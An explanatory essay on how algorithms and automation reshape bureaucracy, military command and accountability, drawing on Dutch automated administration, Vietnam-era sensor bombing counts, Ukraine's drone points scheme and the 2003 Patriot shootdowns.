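# Algorithms in government and military decision-making: what they do to bureaucracy, command and accountability

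## What rationalisation means in an office and in a headquarters

Governments and armed forces use algorithms, step-by-step procedures that a computer carries out, to prepare decisions or to make them. Tax offices use them to calculate assessments, benefits agencies to work out who receives a payment, and air forces to sort surveillance data and suggest targets. People used to do more of this work by reading a file or looking at a photograph and judging each case. Software does it faster and more consistently, but it also changes who decides and who can explain a decision that turns out badly.

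Sociologists say an organisation rationalises when it replaces case-by-case judgment or custom with explicit rules, measurement and calculation, so that its decisions become faster, more uniform and more predictable. Rationalisation is much older than the computer. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of it in government offices in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of a book his widow published after his death in 1920.

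### Weber's office

A modern office has a fixed area of business, and rules set its duties and the means of compulsion its officials may use. Offices form a hierarchy in which higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Officials have expert training, work from written files that they preserve, and keep official money and equipment apart from their own. They follow general rules, which a newcomer can learn. Weber contrasts this with older forms of government, in which a ruler settled matters through individual privileges and favours.

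No real office matches the description exactly. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, stress that Weber meant it as an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided construct that a researcher compares with real organisations to see where they differ. He was not describing the German civil service of his day or recommending a design. The model belongs to what he called legal rule, under which people obey because they believe the orders are lawful. Under traditional rule they obey out of respect for custom, and under charismatic rule because they believe in an exceptional leader.

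Weber wrote that bureaucracy works "without regard for persons" and develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", because officials then keep love, hatred and whatever else can't be calculated out of their work. This helps an applicant whom the clerk happens to dislike, but may hurt one with an unusual problem.

Weber's distinction between formal and substantive rationality helps to separate the two situations. A decision is formally rational if the official applied a general rule or a calculation correctly. It is substantively rational if it serves the purpose or value behind the rule, such as safety, need or fairness. A decision can meet one standard without meeting the other, as happened with Dutch speeding fines. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) report in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing used to have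 a chance of a lower fine from the public prosecutor. The automated system that the Netherlands introduced in 1990 set a fixed fine based on the recorded speed, and the prosecutor could no longer reduce it on that ground. Fining a driver in full when the sign was missing follows the rule correctly but does nothing for road safety.

### From the caseworker to the system's designer

Bovens and Zouridis, Dutch scholars of public administration, studied how computers had changed discretion, the freedom an official or officer has to decide how a rule or order applies to a particular case. They began with what the American political scientist Michael Lipsky had called street-level bureaucrats, the public employees who deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion.

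Until the mid-1960s, officials at the Dutch student grants department used their own judgement in deciding grants. They knew many applicants personally and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. If a shopkeeper kept poor accounts, they estimated the family's income. They might give a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

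The department then brought in computers, at first to store data and print letters. Each automated step needed standard input from the step before, so officials had to formalise more and more of the assessment. By the early 1980s the allocating officer could do little except accept or reject the award the computer proposed, and in practice pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law laid down the whole assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the allocating officers. A person considered the merits of a case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call an organisation at this stage a screen-level bureaucracy.

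From about 1996 the agency began to turn into what they call a system-level bureaucracy. Applicants increasingly entered their own data, and other agencies' databases supplied the rest. Once an organisation has completed this change, no employee handles routine cases. Some employees design and maintain the system, others manage production, and a few answer questions or deal with objections.

Discretion moves from caseworkers to designers, programmers and legal specialists who never meet an applicant. They still have to choose a definition of income, or turn a vague word in a statute into a condition that a program can test. In the student grants system, they translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading of a rule affects everyone the rule applies to, not just the people on one caseload, until a court or a minister notices.

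Automation had grown by the time Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* (2020). Computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014, and about 90 per cent of the decisions on some 11 million annual income tax returns. The software also selected the cases that officials handled, which were either possible fraud risks or too awkward to program, such as a birth abroad. The tax office's figure for a citizen's income went into a national database that other agencies used to calculate benefits, so one mistake could spread to their decisions. Mistakes were hard to correct because some systems could only attach a note to a wrong entry, not delete it. Even the IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in programs that had been added to over the years.

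Legally, very little had changed. Zouridis and colleagues point out that ministers and senior managers still had to authorise each new application or link between databases. The formal chart of authority does not show how far those managers understood what they were signing.

Fines and child benefit are routine matters, and the law on them has an if/then structure that suits a computer. Bovens and Zouridis confined their claim to such "decision-making factories" and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way. For work that depends on professional expertise, Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021), in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, proposed a further ideal type. An algocracy coordinates its professionals through automated advice, which an algorithm derives from data, where an older organisation would have relied on their common training.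 (Other writers use the word loosely for any rule by algorithm.)

Their test case was KrimPro, which the Berlin police built to predict the risk of domestic burglary by place and time. An earlier thesis on the same case, *The algocracy* (Lorenz, 2019), describes how a central unit runs the system and how rewards and pressure from above encourage its use. Police professionals still plan and decide on operations, but their superiors can also see the prediction they work from, which makes it easier to hold them to it.

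Similar software can affect organisations differently. *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations* (Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels, 2021) compared predictive policing in Berlin and Amsterdam and found tighter hierarchical control in Berlin, but room for professional judgment in Amsterdam. It attributes the difference more to administrative culture and social norms than to technical features. Two cities are a small sample, but the comparison is a reason to look at how an organisation uses a system before crediting or blaming the system.

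### Command, control and the staff

A military headquarters has most of the features on Weber's list, including ranks, written orders and trained officers. Unlike a grants office, it has an opponent who tries to deceive it and will not wait for it to gather all the information it needs.

Soldiers distinguish command from control, though they usually say the two words together. Command is the lawful authority to decide and give orders, with responsibility for the result. Control is how a commander directs forces and learns what they are doing, through reports, maps, radio links and, increasingly, shared screens. A general whose communications fail still has command but has lost much of their control. An engineer who keeps the network running provides the means of control but has no authority to order an attack.

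The commander of a large force cannot read every report or work out every order alone, so a staff of officers gathers information, drafts plans and prepares decisions. Intelligence officers estimate what the enemy can do, operations officers draft the plan, and logistics officers check whether fuel and ammunition will last. Together they develop several courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out the mission, test them against likely enemy reactions and present them to the commander. The commander decides, but mostly among options that other people have prepared. An idea that the staff drops early may never reach the commander, a problem that existed long before headquarters used software.

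Armies differ in how much they let subordinates decide for themselves. Under mission command, the superior states the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it; NATO's definition includes the phrase "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". Under detailed command, superiors also prescribe the method. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on command doctrine, traces mission command to the Prussian reforms of the 19th century, when armies began to move too fast and over too great a distance for one man to direct a battle from the centre. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd later compared mission command to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior, in return, allows wide freedom in how to do so.

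Under mission command, an army deliberately gives subordinates discretion. Sensors and networks weaken the old practical reason for doing so, because a general can now watch a single platoon from far away and may be tempted to direct it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues, optimistically, that Western armies, which are used to delegating, can use AI to give junior leaders more power. The article bases this argument on doctrine and history and does not test it.

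### The kill chain and where software enters it

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. The US armed forces commonly divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Suppose an army is hunting a mobile rocket launcher. Analysts find a likely vehicle in a satellite image or through its radio signals. They fix its position precisely enough to act on, and track it if it moves. At the targeting step, officers check that the vehicle is what they think it is and that the law and their own orders permit an attack, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and choose a weapon. A commander with the necessary authority then approves or refuses the strike based on the target package, the file of imagery, coordinates and reasoning. If the commander approves, a crew engages the target. Afterwards, analysts assess whether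 the strike destroyed the launcher and what else it hit.

Much of the targeting process takes place before the first detection. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) use a broader cycle of four phases. Commanders set the goals, staffs identify targets and draw up lists, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the effect. The phases overlap in practice, and a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three.

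A decision-support system is software that gathers data, ranks options or recommends action, while a human formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when developers wrote them as elaborate decision trees. Newer ones contain models trained on large amounts of data, for example to recognise vehicles in a video feed or to pick out useful passages in intercepted messages. The paper places these systems in Boyd's "OODA loop", a cycle in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, trying to do so faster than the enemy. The software turns raw intelligence into a picture of the situation, then generates and ranks courses of action, so it has shaped the earlier steps of the loop by the time the commander decides.

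In mid-2025, Blanchard and Bruun judged that useful algorithmic support for setting the overall goals of targeting was more an aspiration than a reality. They found reports of systems being used later in the targeting cycle. Some flagged people as possible targets because data on their habits resembled data on existing suspects, and others tracked a chosen target's location. Software can also help estimate damage after an attack. Some commentators hope it will improve civilian harm mitigation, in which staff map where civilians are, propose lower-risk options and investigate civilian casualties.

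A decision-support system is different from an autonomous weapon system, which, once somebody has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An autonomous weapon system need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction can depend on a setting, since some air-defence systems have a manual mode, in which an operator must order the launch, and an automatic mode, in which they fire on their own.

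### What a human approval is worth

The safety of decision support therefore depends on the person who reads the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt, as when an official follows the screen even though it contradicts the file or what they can see for themselves. Relying on a machine is not in itself a bias, since it is sensible to trust a calculator.

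Evidence from Dutch offices suggests that partial automation may encourage officials to rely too heavily on software. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson on public agencies that used expert systems, which are programs that encode legal rules. The legal quality of decisions rose strongly where the program covered the whole decision. Most errors occurred where it covered only part, because officials then trusted it too much. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that the screen-level office, where a person still works at the keyboard, might be the worst of their three types. Military decision support is also incomplete by design and leaves the remainder to a person, although an air strike is very different from a grant application.

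A system with a "human in the loop" cannot act until a person approves. The Dutch grants officer of the early 1980s was in the loop, because an award formally needed the officer's acceptance. Meaningful human control also requires that the person have the information, time and power to change the outcome. By that standard, the grants officer had very little control. A military officer who receives a target package without the underlying images, or with a long queue of others behind it, may have no more.

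Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. Those who are accountable for a decision may not control it. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a program that nobody in the ministry can read, while the contractor who chose its definitions answers to no one outside the firm. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that a human must be ultimately responsible because a court can convict and punish a commander but not a robot. How the law divides responsibility among the people involved is a separate question and is still disputed.

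### Why organisations do it, and what they lose

The case of the girl who could sew shows the risk of leaving decisions to a caseworker's discretion. General rules protect people from the moods and prejudices of individual officials, and officials without discretion have no favours to sell. Zouridis and colleagues worry about system-level bureaucracy but credit it with decisions that are faster and in many respects fairer. Auditors can also inspect explicit rules. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that agencies publish their decision trees and checklists online so that citizens could check the reasoning and challenge it in court, which they could not have done with the department head's opinion of students who owned cars.

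The case for using algorithms in the military is similar. Tired or angry soldiers make mistakes, and some break the law. Analysts cannot look at all the imagery that sensors collect, and software that sorts it may flag a school or hospital they would have missed.

Critics first point to exceptional cases, which legislators cannot all foresee and which an official with discretion could sometimes correct. Bovens and Zouridis argue that once software applies the rule without that official, arbitrariness returns as rigidity. They recommended hardship clauses and a right to have a person review one's case. Both take time and bring back some of the unevenness that the system was meant to remove, so an agency under pressure to save money has a reason to keep them narrow.

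Some choices that look technical are political and moral. A tax office must set the score above which a return counts as suspicious. If it sets the score low, inspectors will trouble many honest people, and if it sets it high, more fraud will get through. The same trade-off applies to software that nominates people as targets, but the consequences for someone wrongly flagged are far worse. A programmer may set these thresholds without anyone else noticing that there was a decision to make.

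Publishing rules helps only if someone can still find them in the code. In the Dutch child benefit and tax systems, even the experts could not find them. In *Rule by Algorithm*, an essay on bureaucracy in fiction and politics, Irimia and Foster recall the philosopher Hannah Arendt's phrase for an administration in which no one can be held responsible, "rule by Nobody". Arendt was writing in 1970 about offices staffed by people. Software can make the problem worse, because a clerk who cannot give a reason can at least refer the question to a superior.

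These objections matter more for some decisions than for others. A speed limit is a number, so a camera can almost always apply it well. No if/then rule settles whether an attack would harm too many civilians for what it achieves, because that requires weighing the harm against the gain. The chance to correct a mistake also differs. In Weber's hierarchy, a citizen can appeal to a higher office, and even the Dutch motorist could write to the prosecutor after the fine arrived. A person on a target list usually does not know of the decision and has no office to write to before the strike.

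## Counting as a way to command: sensors in Vietnam and drone points in Ukraine

In the late 1960s the US Air Force began using a system of sensors and computers called Igloo White to detect North Vietnamese trucks in the jungle of southern Laos and predict where they would be, so that aircraft could bomb them. The Air Force judged the campaign largely by the number of trucks it claimed to have hit. In Ukraine, drone crews now film their strikes, officials check the footage, and units earn points that they spend on equipment. Commanders can use such counts to follow how the fighting is going, but the counts also give troops a reason to report, or to attack, whatever is rewarded.

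### How Igloo White worked

The Ho Chi Minh Trail was a network of roads and paths through Laos by which North Vietnam sent troops and supplies to the war in South Vietnam. By 1966 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not stopping the traffic. He asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the government, to study a barrier instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) recounts that McNamara went ahead with the idea even though the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the senior commanders in the Pacific opposed it. The electronic part of the barrier, in Laos, went into service, but the manned part between the two Vietnams never got beyond a few strongpoints.

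It used some 20,000 sensors, most of which aircraft dropped along the trail. Some hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes and picked up sound with microphones. Others stuck in the ground like darts, showing only an antenna that looked like a weed. Many of these detected the vibration of feet and wheels. Crews dropped the sensors in strings of five or six, expecting at least three in each string to survive. The batteries ran down after a few weeks, so the crews had to drop more.

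The signals were too weak to reach the control centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them. At the centre, two IBM 360-65 computers matched each signal to the sensor's known position and an electronic map of the trail. When the sensors in a string went off one after another, analysts could work out a convoy's direction and speed and estimate when it would reach the next stretch of road. Seventh Air Force headquarters in Saigon kept control of the strikes, and in good conditions aircraft could arrive within five minutes.

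The sensors could not give the exact position of a truck. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that aircraft therefore bombed the whole zone, using bombs designed to cover a wide area. Under a technique called Commando Bolt, crews attacked at night on coordinates calculated from the sensor signals. Igloo White could find and track a convoy, but it gave little help with the last step of the kill chain, assessing what the bombs had hit.

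Wind, thunder and frogs set the sensors off, and the North Vietnamese soon learned to trigger them on purpose. They drove animals up the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool the chemical sensors that detected human sweat and urine. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history of the campaign, adds that they may have played recordings of truck noise. A North Vietnamese general later claimed that his men knew where to search for sensors because the aircraft dropping them dived at a shallower angle than aircraft on bombing runs. The sensors also covered only the routes the Americans knew about, while the North Vietnamese were building a mile or two of new road a day.

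### The 46,000 trucks

Seventh Air Force claimed that its aircraft had destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over four dry seasons, which ran from November to May, when most of the traffic moved. The claims rose from about 6,000 in 1968–69 to more than 19,000 in 1970–71, even after the Air Force tightened its criteria and subtracted 1,500 from the later figure. These totals cover the whole bombing campaign, and the published data do not show how many of the trucks were found through Igloo White. The most effective aircraft, the AC-130 gunship, mostly found its targets with its own sensors.

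The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972), a declassified secret memorandum, compared the Air Force's claims with what the agency knew of North Vietnam's stock of trucks. For 1971, the Air Force reported nearly 18,000 trucks destroyed and 7,000 damaged. The CIA estimated that North Vietnam then had 18,000 to 23,000 trucks in total. Intelligence agencies in Washington had long distrusted pilots' reports, so they counted only 75 per cent of the trucks reported destroyed and 25 per cent of those reported damaged. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes this as discounting 75 per cent of the claims, a much harsher rule than the memorandum's.

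Even the reduced figures were inconsistent with estimates of North Vietnam's truck imports and stock. They put losses in North Vietnam and Laos at about 47,600 trucks from 1965 to 1971. Over the same years North Vietnam imported an estimated 36,400, and its stock roughly doubled from the 10,000 to 12,000 it had held early in the war. If the import and stock estimates were right, the true losses were between 23,000 and 30,000. The CIA accepted that it might have missed some imports, but it also thought that its formula might still credit pilots with destroying too many trucks.

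According to HistoryNet, conservative intelligence estimates put the number of trucks in Laos in the 1970–71 dry season at 2,500 to 3,000. To reach the number of hits claimed for that season, American aircraft would have had to hit the entire fleet at least six times over, and North Vietnam would have had to replace it each time.

The Air Force has had defenders, including its historian Eduard Mark, who found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He thought this showed that the claims were not absurd on their face, but did not prove them. But imports are an uncertain guide to losses. Nalty points out that North Vietnam was preparing a major offensive for the spring of 1972 and would have ordered more trucks for it whether or not the bombing had destroyed the old ones.

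### Why the count went wrong

Crews bombing at night saw flashes and perhaps a fire. Nalty writes that analysts had little more than counts of explosions to verify the damage. The Air Force added up the crews' reports, and the total became the main evidence that the campaign was working. Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations for Seventh Air Force, said afterwards that nobody could prove Commando Bolt had destroyed a single truck.

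The B-57G, a bomber modified for night attack, shows how readily the Air Force accepted such reports. In one season its crews reported destroying or damaging over 1,900 trucks, and they listed fewer than 100 of these as only damaged. Project CHECO, an Air Force programme that wrote reports on the war as it went on, thought this made the results even more impressive. It could equally have been a reason to doubt them, since bombs dropped in the dark might be expected to leave more trucks damaged but not destroyed. Slay later called the aircraft a "disaster", because haze dulled its sensors and it could stay over the trail for an hour at most.

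When daytime reconnaissance flights failed to find all the wrecks, airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" had taken them. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on military targeting, tells the story and concludes that the system's own output was the only measure of its performance, and that nobody outside had the standing to challenge it. This describes the air campaign's own accounting well, but outsiders did object. In 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee noted that the latest claims exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. (The essay credits this remark to the CIA.) But critics also started from the pilots' reports when they discounted the claims, so they reduced the errors without removing them.

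A check that did not depend on the pilots could produce a much lower count. The CIA's *Rolling Thunder* recounts that a task force spent September 1965 to March 1966 examining photographs from every reconnaissance mission over North Vietnam for damaged bridges. It found that 216 had been destroyed in the first year of bombing, while the most conservative assessments at the time had put the number at 657. Trucks under a jungle canopy were much harder to check than bridges.

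Even an accurate count of trucks would not have shown whether the campaign was reducing the flow of men and supplies to the south, which was its purpose. North Vietnam's allies replaced its trucks at their own expense. Thomas Thayer, who had headed a Pentagon office that analysed the war, estimated that more than two-thirds of the cargo that started down the trail reached the battlefield. George Keegan, the intelligence chief at Seventh Air Force in 1968–69, thought air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's logistics. Nalty concludes that the campaign did no more than inconvenience the North Vietnamese.

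In the ground war, American units reported the number of enemy dead after an engagement, known as the body count. Headquarters added up the reports to judge whether the enemy was losing men faster than it could replace them. Senior officers also judged their subordinates by the body count, which gave units a reason to report high figures and to count dead villagers as guerrillas. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, American advisers graded the security and development of hamlets in their districts every month. A computer in Saigon turned the grades into national figures for how much of the population lived under government control. An adviser who gave poor grades was partly reporting his own lack of progress. Officials in Washington who read either figure could not see the doubts of the people who had made the original reports.

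Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), which Artificial Bureaucracy summarises, helps explain why commanders kept using figures that so many people distrusted. Porter, a historian, argues that organisations adopt quantitative rules because numbers are easier to defend than judgment, whether or not they are more accurate. An officer who said that traffic on the trail seemed lighter would have to justify that impression, but if he produced a table of trucks destroyed, a critic would have to find fault with the method behind it. The intelligence agencies' formula was also easier to defend, because an analyst could take off a quarter of the kills without saying which pilots he disbelieved. Numbers also make convenient goals, such as the thousand targeting decisions an hour that the US Army later hoped to reach with its Maven software.

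### How a Ukrainian drone unit earns points

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, which most people call ePoints, began in 2024. Brave1, a government agency for defence technology, devised it. Units earn points for killing or seriously wounding Russian soldiers and for destroying equipment, and they spend the points in an online shop, the Brave1 Market.

A Washington Post report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), describes a claim by the Spartan Brigade from April 2026. The attacking drone's camera showed a Russian soldier in a field raising his hands above his head and starting to run before the picture cut out. A second video, from a surveillance drone, showed him lying motionless. At least two videos must support each claim. According to an article that MEXC reposted, a unit compiles its footage into a daily montage, which defence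 ministry experts review before awarding any points.

According to the office of the President of Ukraine, Volodymyr Zelensky said that drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in a single year and that each strike was recorded. That is an average of more than 2,200 strikes a day to watch, usually with more than one video of each.

*Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that units used points to order that many drones in less than a year. Together with ground robots and electronic jamming equipment, the orders were worth more than 33 billion hryvnias, or roughly $750 million. About 95 per cent of drone units had joined the points scheme by April 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent (2026). Units can also buy single components, such as cameras and radio receivers, to adapt a drone to a particular job.

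Brave1 also ranks the units. Petrov, in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*, reports that they earned 914,101 points in one May, including 101,074 earned by a special operations centre of the security service. Analysts study the top-ranked units for methods that others could copy, and try to improve the lowest-ranked ones.

### Steering by price

The full list of point values is secret, but officials have published examples. Petrov cites 12 points for a Russian casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one. The Post reports that in the autumn of 2025 officials doubled the award for killing or gravely wounding a soldier. If 12 is the doubled figure, the earlier award was 6 points.

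Suppose a crew has time for only one attack before it must move. It can either strike two infantrymen crossing a field or immobilise a tank. The table assumes that the values for tanks stayed the same when the value of a soldier doubled.

| What the crew hits | Points when a soldier is worth 6 | Points when a soldier is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Two soldiers | 12 | 24 |
| One tank, immobilised | 20 | 20 |
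| Four soldiers | 24 | 48 |
| One tank, destroyed | 40 | 40 |

Before the change, the two soldiers earned a crew fewer points than the tank. They now earn more, as they would at any value above 10 points per soldier. Four soldiers also now earn more than a destroyed tank. A real crew would also consider its chance of success and how many drones each attack would use, but the new value pushes every crew towards attacking soldiers, and no commander has had to order anyone to leave tanks alone.

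Other published figures do not fit this tariff. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put a destroyed tank at 8 points that August and a drone pilot at 25. The article that MEXC reposted also gives a tank 8 points, as of June 2025, and already gives an ordinary soldier 12. By those figures a soldier was worth more than a tank, but by Petrov's a destroyed tank is worth more than three soldiers. Either officials have changed the value of a tank several times over or some of the reports are wrong. The list is secret, so it is hard to tell which.

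Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, says battlefield conditions made it necessary to award more points for hitting Russian soldiers. Ukrainian drones had been destroying Russian vehicles so quickly that the Russians pulled them back from the front and sent small groups of infantry forward instead. Officials have since made Russian drone pilots worth twice as many points as infantrymen and added snipers' kills and air-defence missions to the scheme. hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* describes a plan to vary the points with the range of the strike, which would let the ministry draw units towards targets nearer to the front or further behind it by changing one number. dev.ua reports that the points were meant from the start to gather good data from the battlefield and adjust priorities quickly.

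As under mission command, the crew still chooses what to attack and how. But a points list gives the value of each target without the aim behind it, so a crew cannot easily tell when a target worth fewer points matters more. Assigning points to targets also makes responsibility less clear. The crew answers for the strike it makes, but an official in Kyiv who doubles the points for an enemy soldier influences thousands of strikes without ordering any of them.

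### Fair rewards or bad incentives

Supporters say the scheme sends equipment to the units that use it best. One purpose of the points was to shake up a defence ministry that had underrated small drone teams. Ordinary procurement is slow, while delivery through the market now takes about ten days on average, according to the ministry's figures in Particle.news' *Ukraine Expands Brave1 e‑Points Market to Let Units Buy Components*. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, speaks of "clear incentives, fair rewards" in a ministry statement. Headquarters also gets a filmed record of what its drones hit, which the US Air Force never had in Laos.

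The biggest difference from Vietnam is the video. A Ukrainian crew normally sees its target, a second camera can show the result, and somebody outside the unit decides whether the claim counts. But Ukrainian units have more to gain from a false claim, because a confirmed kill earns them weapons. The people who check the claims also work for the ministry that runs the scheme and publishes its successes, and the Post could not independently verify the Spartan Brigade's videos. Drones also cannot film everything. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, notes that Ukraine's casualty figures do not separate the dead from the wounded, and that it is unclear how many of the wounded return to the front.

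Ukraine's count is also closer to its declared aim than the truck count was. Zelensky said in January 2026 that Russian losses of about 50,000 a month would exceed the reinforcements Moscow could send, so he was asking his forces for casualties, which the points reward. Defence officials put Russian losses in April at more than 35,200. The Post attributes the high toll partly to the new points tariff and partly to Russia's habit of sending masses of troops against Ukrainian positions, but nobody can tell from the monthly total how much each contributed.

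Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, warns that killing infantry will not be enough to win the war. He sees the fight as mostly between the two sides' drone units, and thinks Ukraine also needs to strike further behind the front. The extra points for hitting enemy drone pilots and the plan to adjust points for range suggest that officials see the problem too. They can correct a point value within days, but only once they notice it is wrong.

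One objection is that units will neglect work that earns no points, such as watching a quiet road so that the infantry can sleep. The ministry has partly addressed this by awarding points for reconnaissance and for supply runs by ground robots. Another danger is that poorly supplied units will fall further behind, because a unit short of drones makes fewer strikes and so earns fewer points to buy more. Units can also buy drones with ordinary money, which reduces this effect.

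The moral objection is that the state assigns a point value to killing a person. Armies have always rewarded killing with medals and promotion, but a fixed scale of points can influence a decision that the law of war governs. In the figures that MEXC reposted, wounding a drone pilot earned 15 points and killing him earned 25. A crew that had already wounded a pilot would then have a reason to strike again, although the law forbids attacking someone whose wounds have put him out of the fight. Under the more recent figures, seriously wounding an ordinary soldier earns as many points as killing him, which removes that incentive.

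In Vietnam the distortion is visible in the records because the claims can be compared with imports, stocks and missing wrecks. Distortion in Ukraine would be harder to detect, since a unit could submit only genuine videos and still have picked the wrong targets, and the footage doesn't show the targets it passed over. To find out whether points worsen those choices, someone would have to compare the targets crews attacked before and after a change in point values with the requests for help that nearby infantry were sending at the time.

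## Patriot missile crews in 2003 and experiments on deference to machines

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both times the system had wrongly reported an incoming missile, and the crew acted on the report. The crews had the authority to hold fire, but little time and few ways to check the report. Researchers have since run experiments on civilians and officer cadets to measure how often people follow a machine when it is wrong and how often they ignore it when it is right.

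### An automatic mode from another war

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. Its computer tracks each object the radar detects and classifies it by how it flies and whether it answers a coded radio challenge. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace than Safeguard did, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

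The Army later upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of the engagement. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident in the system after the war. It then cut training and put less experienced crews in charge of Patriot. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble. His account presents his own warning as correct, but the official inquiries of 2004 and 2005 support his main points.

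### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, while a Patriot crew watched for ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

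The crew could challenge the track through IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system in which an aircraft automatically identifies itself in reply to a radio signal. They sent the encrypted challenge, known as Mode 4, and got no reply. The RAF inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment.

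The missing reply was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because the computer had already used it to classify the track. The crew's check repeated part of that process and did not test the classification independently.

Others might have known that a Tornado was returning, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider airspace. They could also have waited, though that might have killed them if the missile had been real. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

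Whoever programmed the classification criteria had made much of the decision before that night. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. Bovens and Zouridis found the same shift of discretion to designers in the Dutch grants office, but in the Patriot case anyone who wanted to object had only a minute to do so.

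US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Its officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty IFF. The RAF inquiry agreed that the IFF was faulty but listed this as one of eight contributory factors, which also included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He was probably right, but this left no identifiable person to answer for the classification criteria.

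### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They told batteries to leave the system in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer supervising engagements at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant the batteries to prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed target, found no ballistic missile there, and homed in on a nearby F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

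The new precaution gave a human the final step, but the effect of that step depended on a setting that the director had forgotten or never known about. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures. The official summary did not explain the mistake.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because, it said, there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished either.

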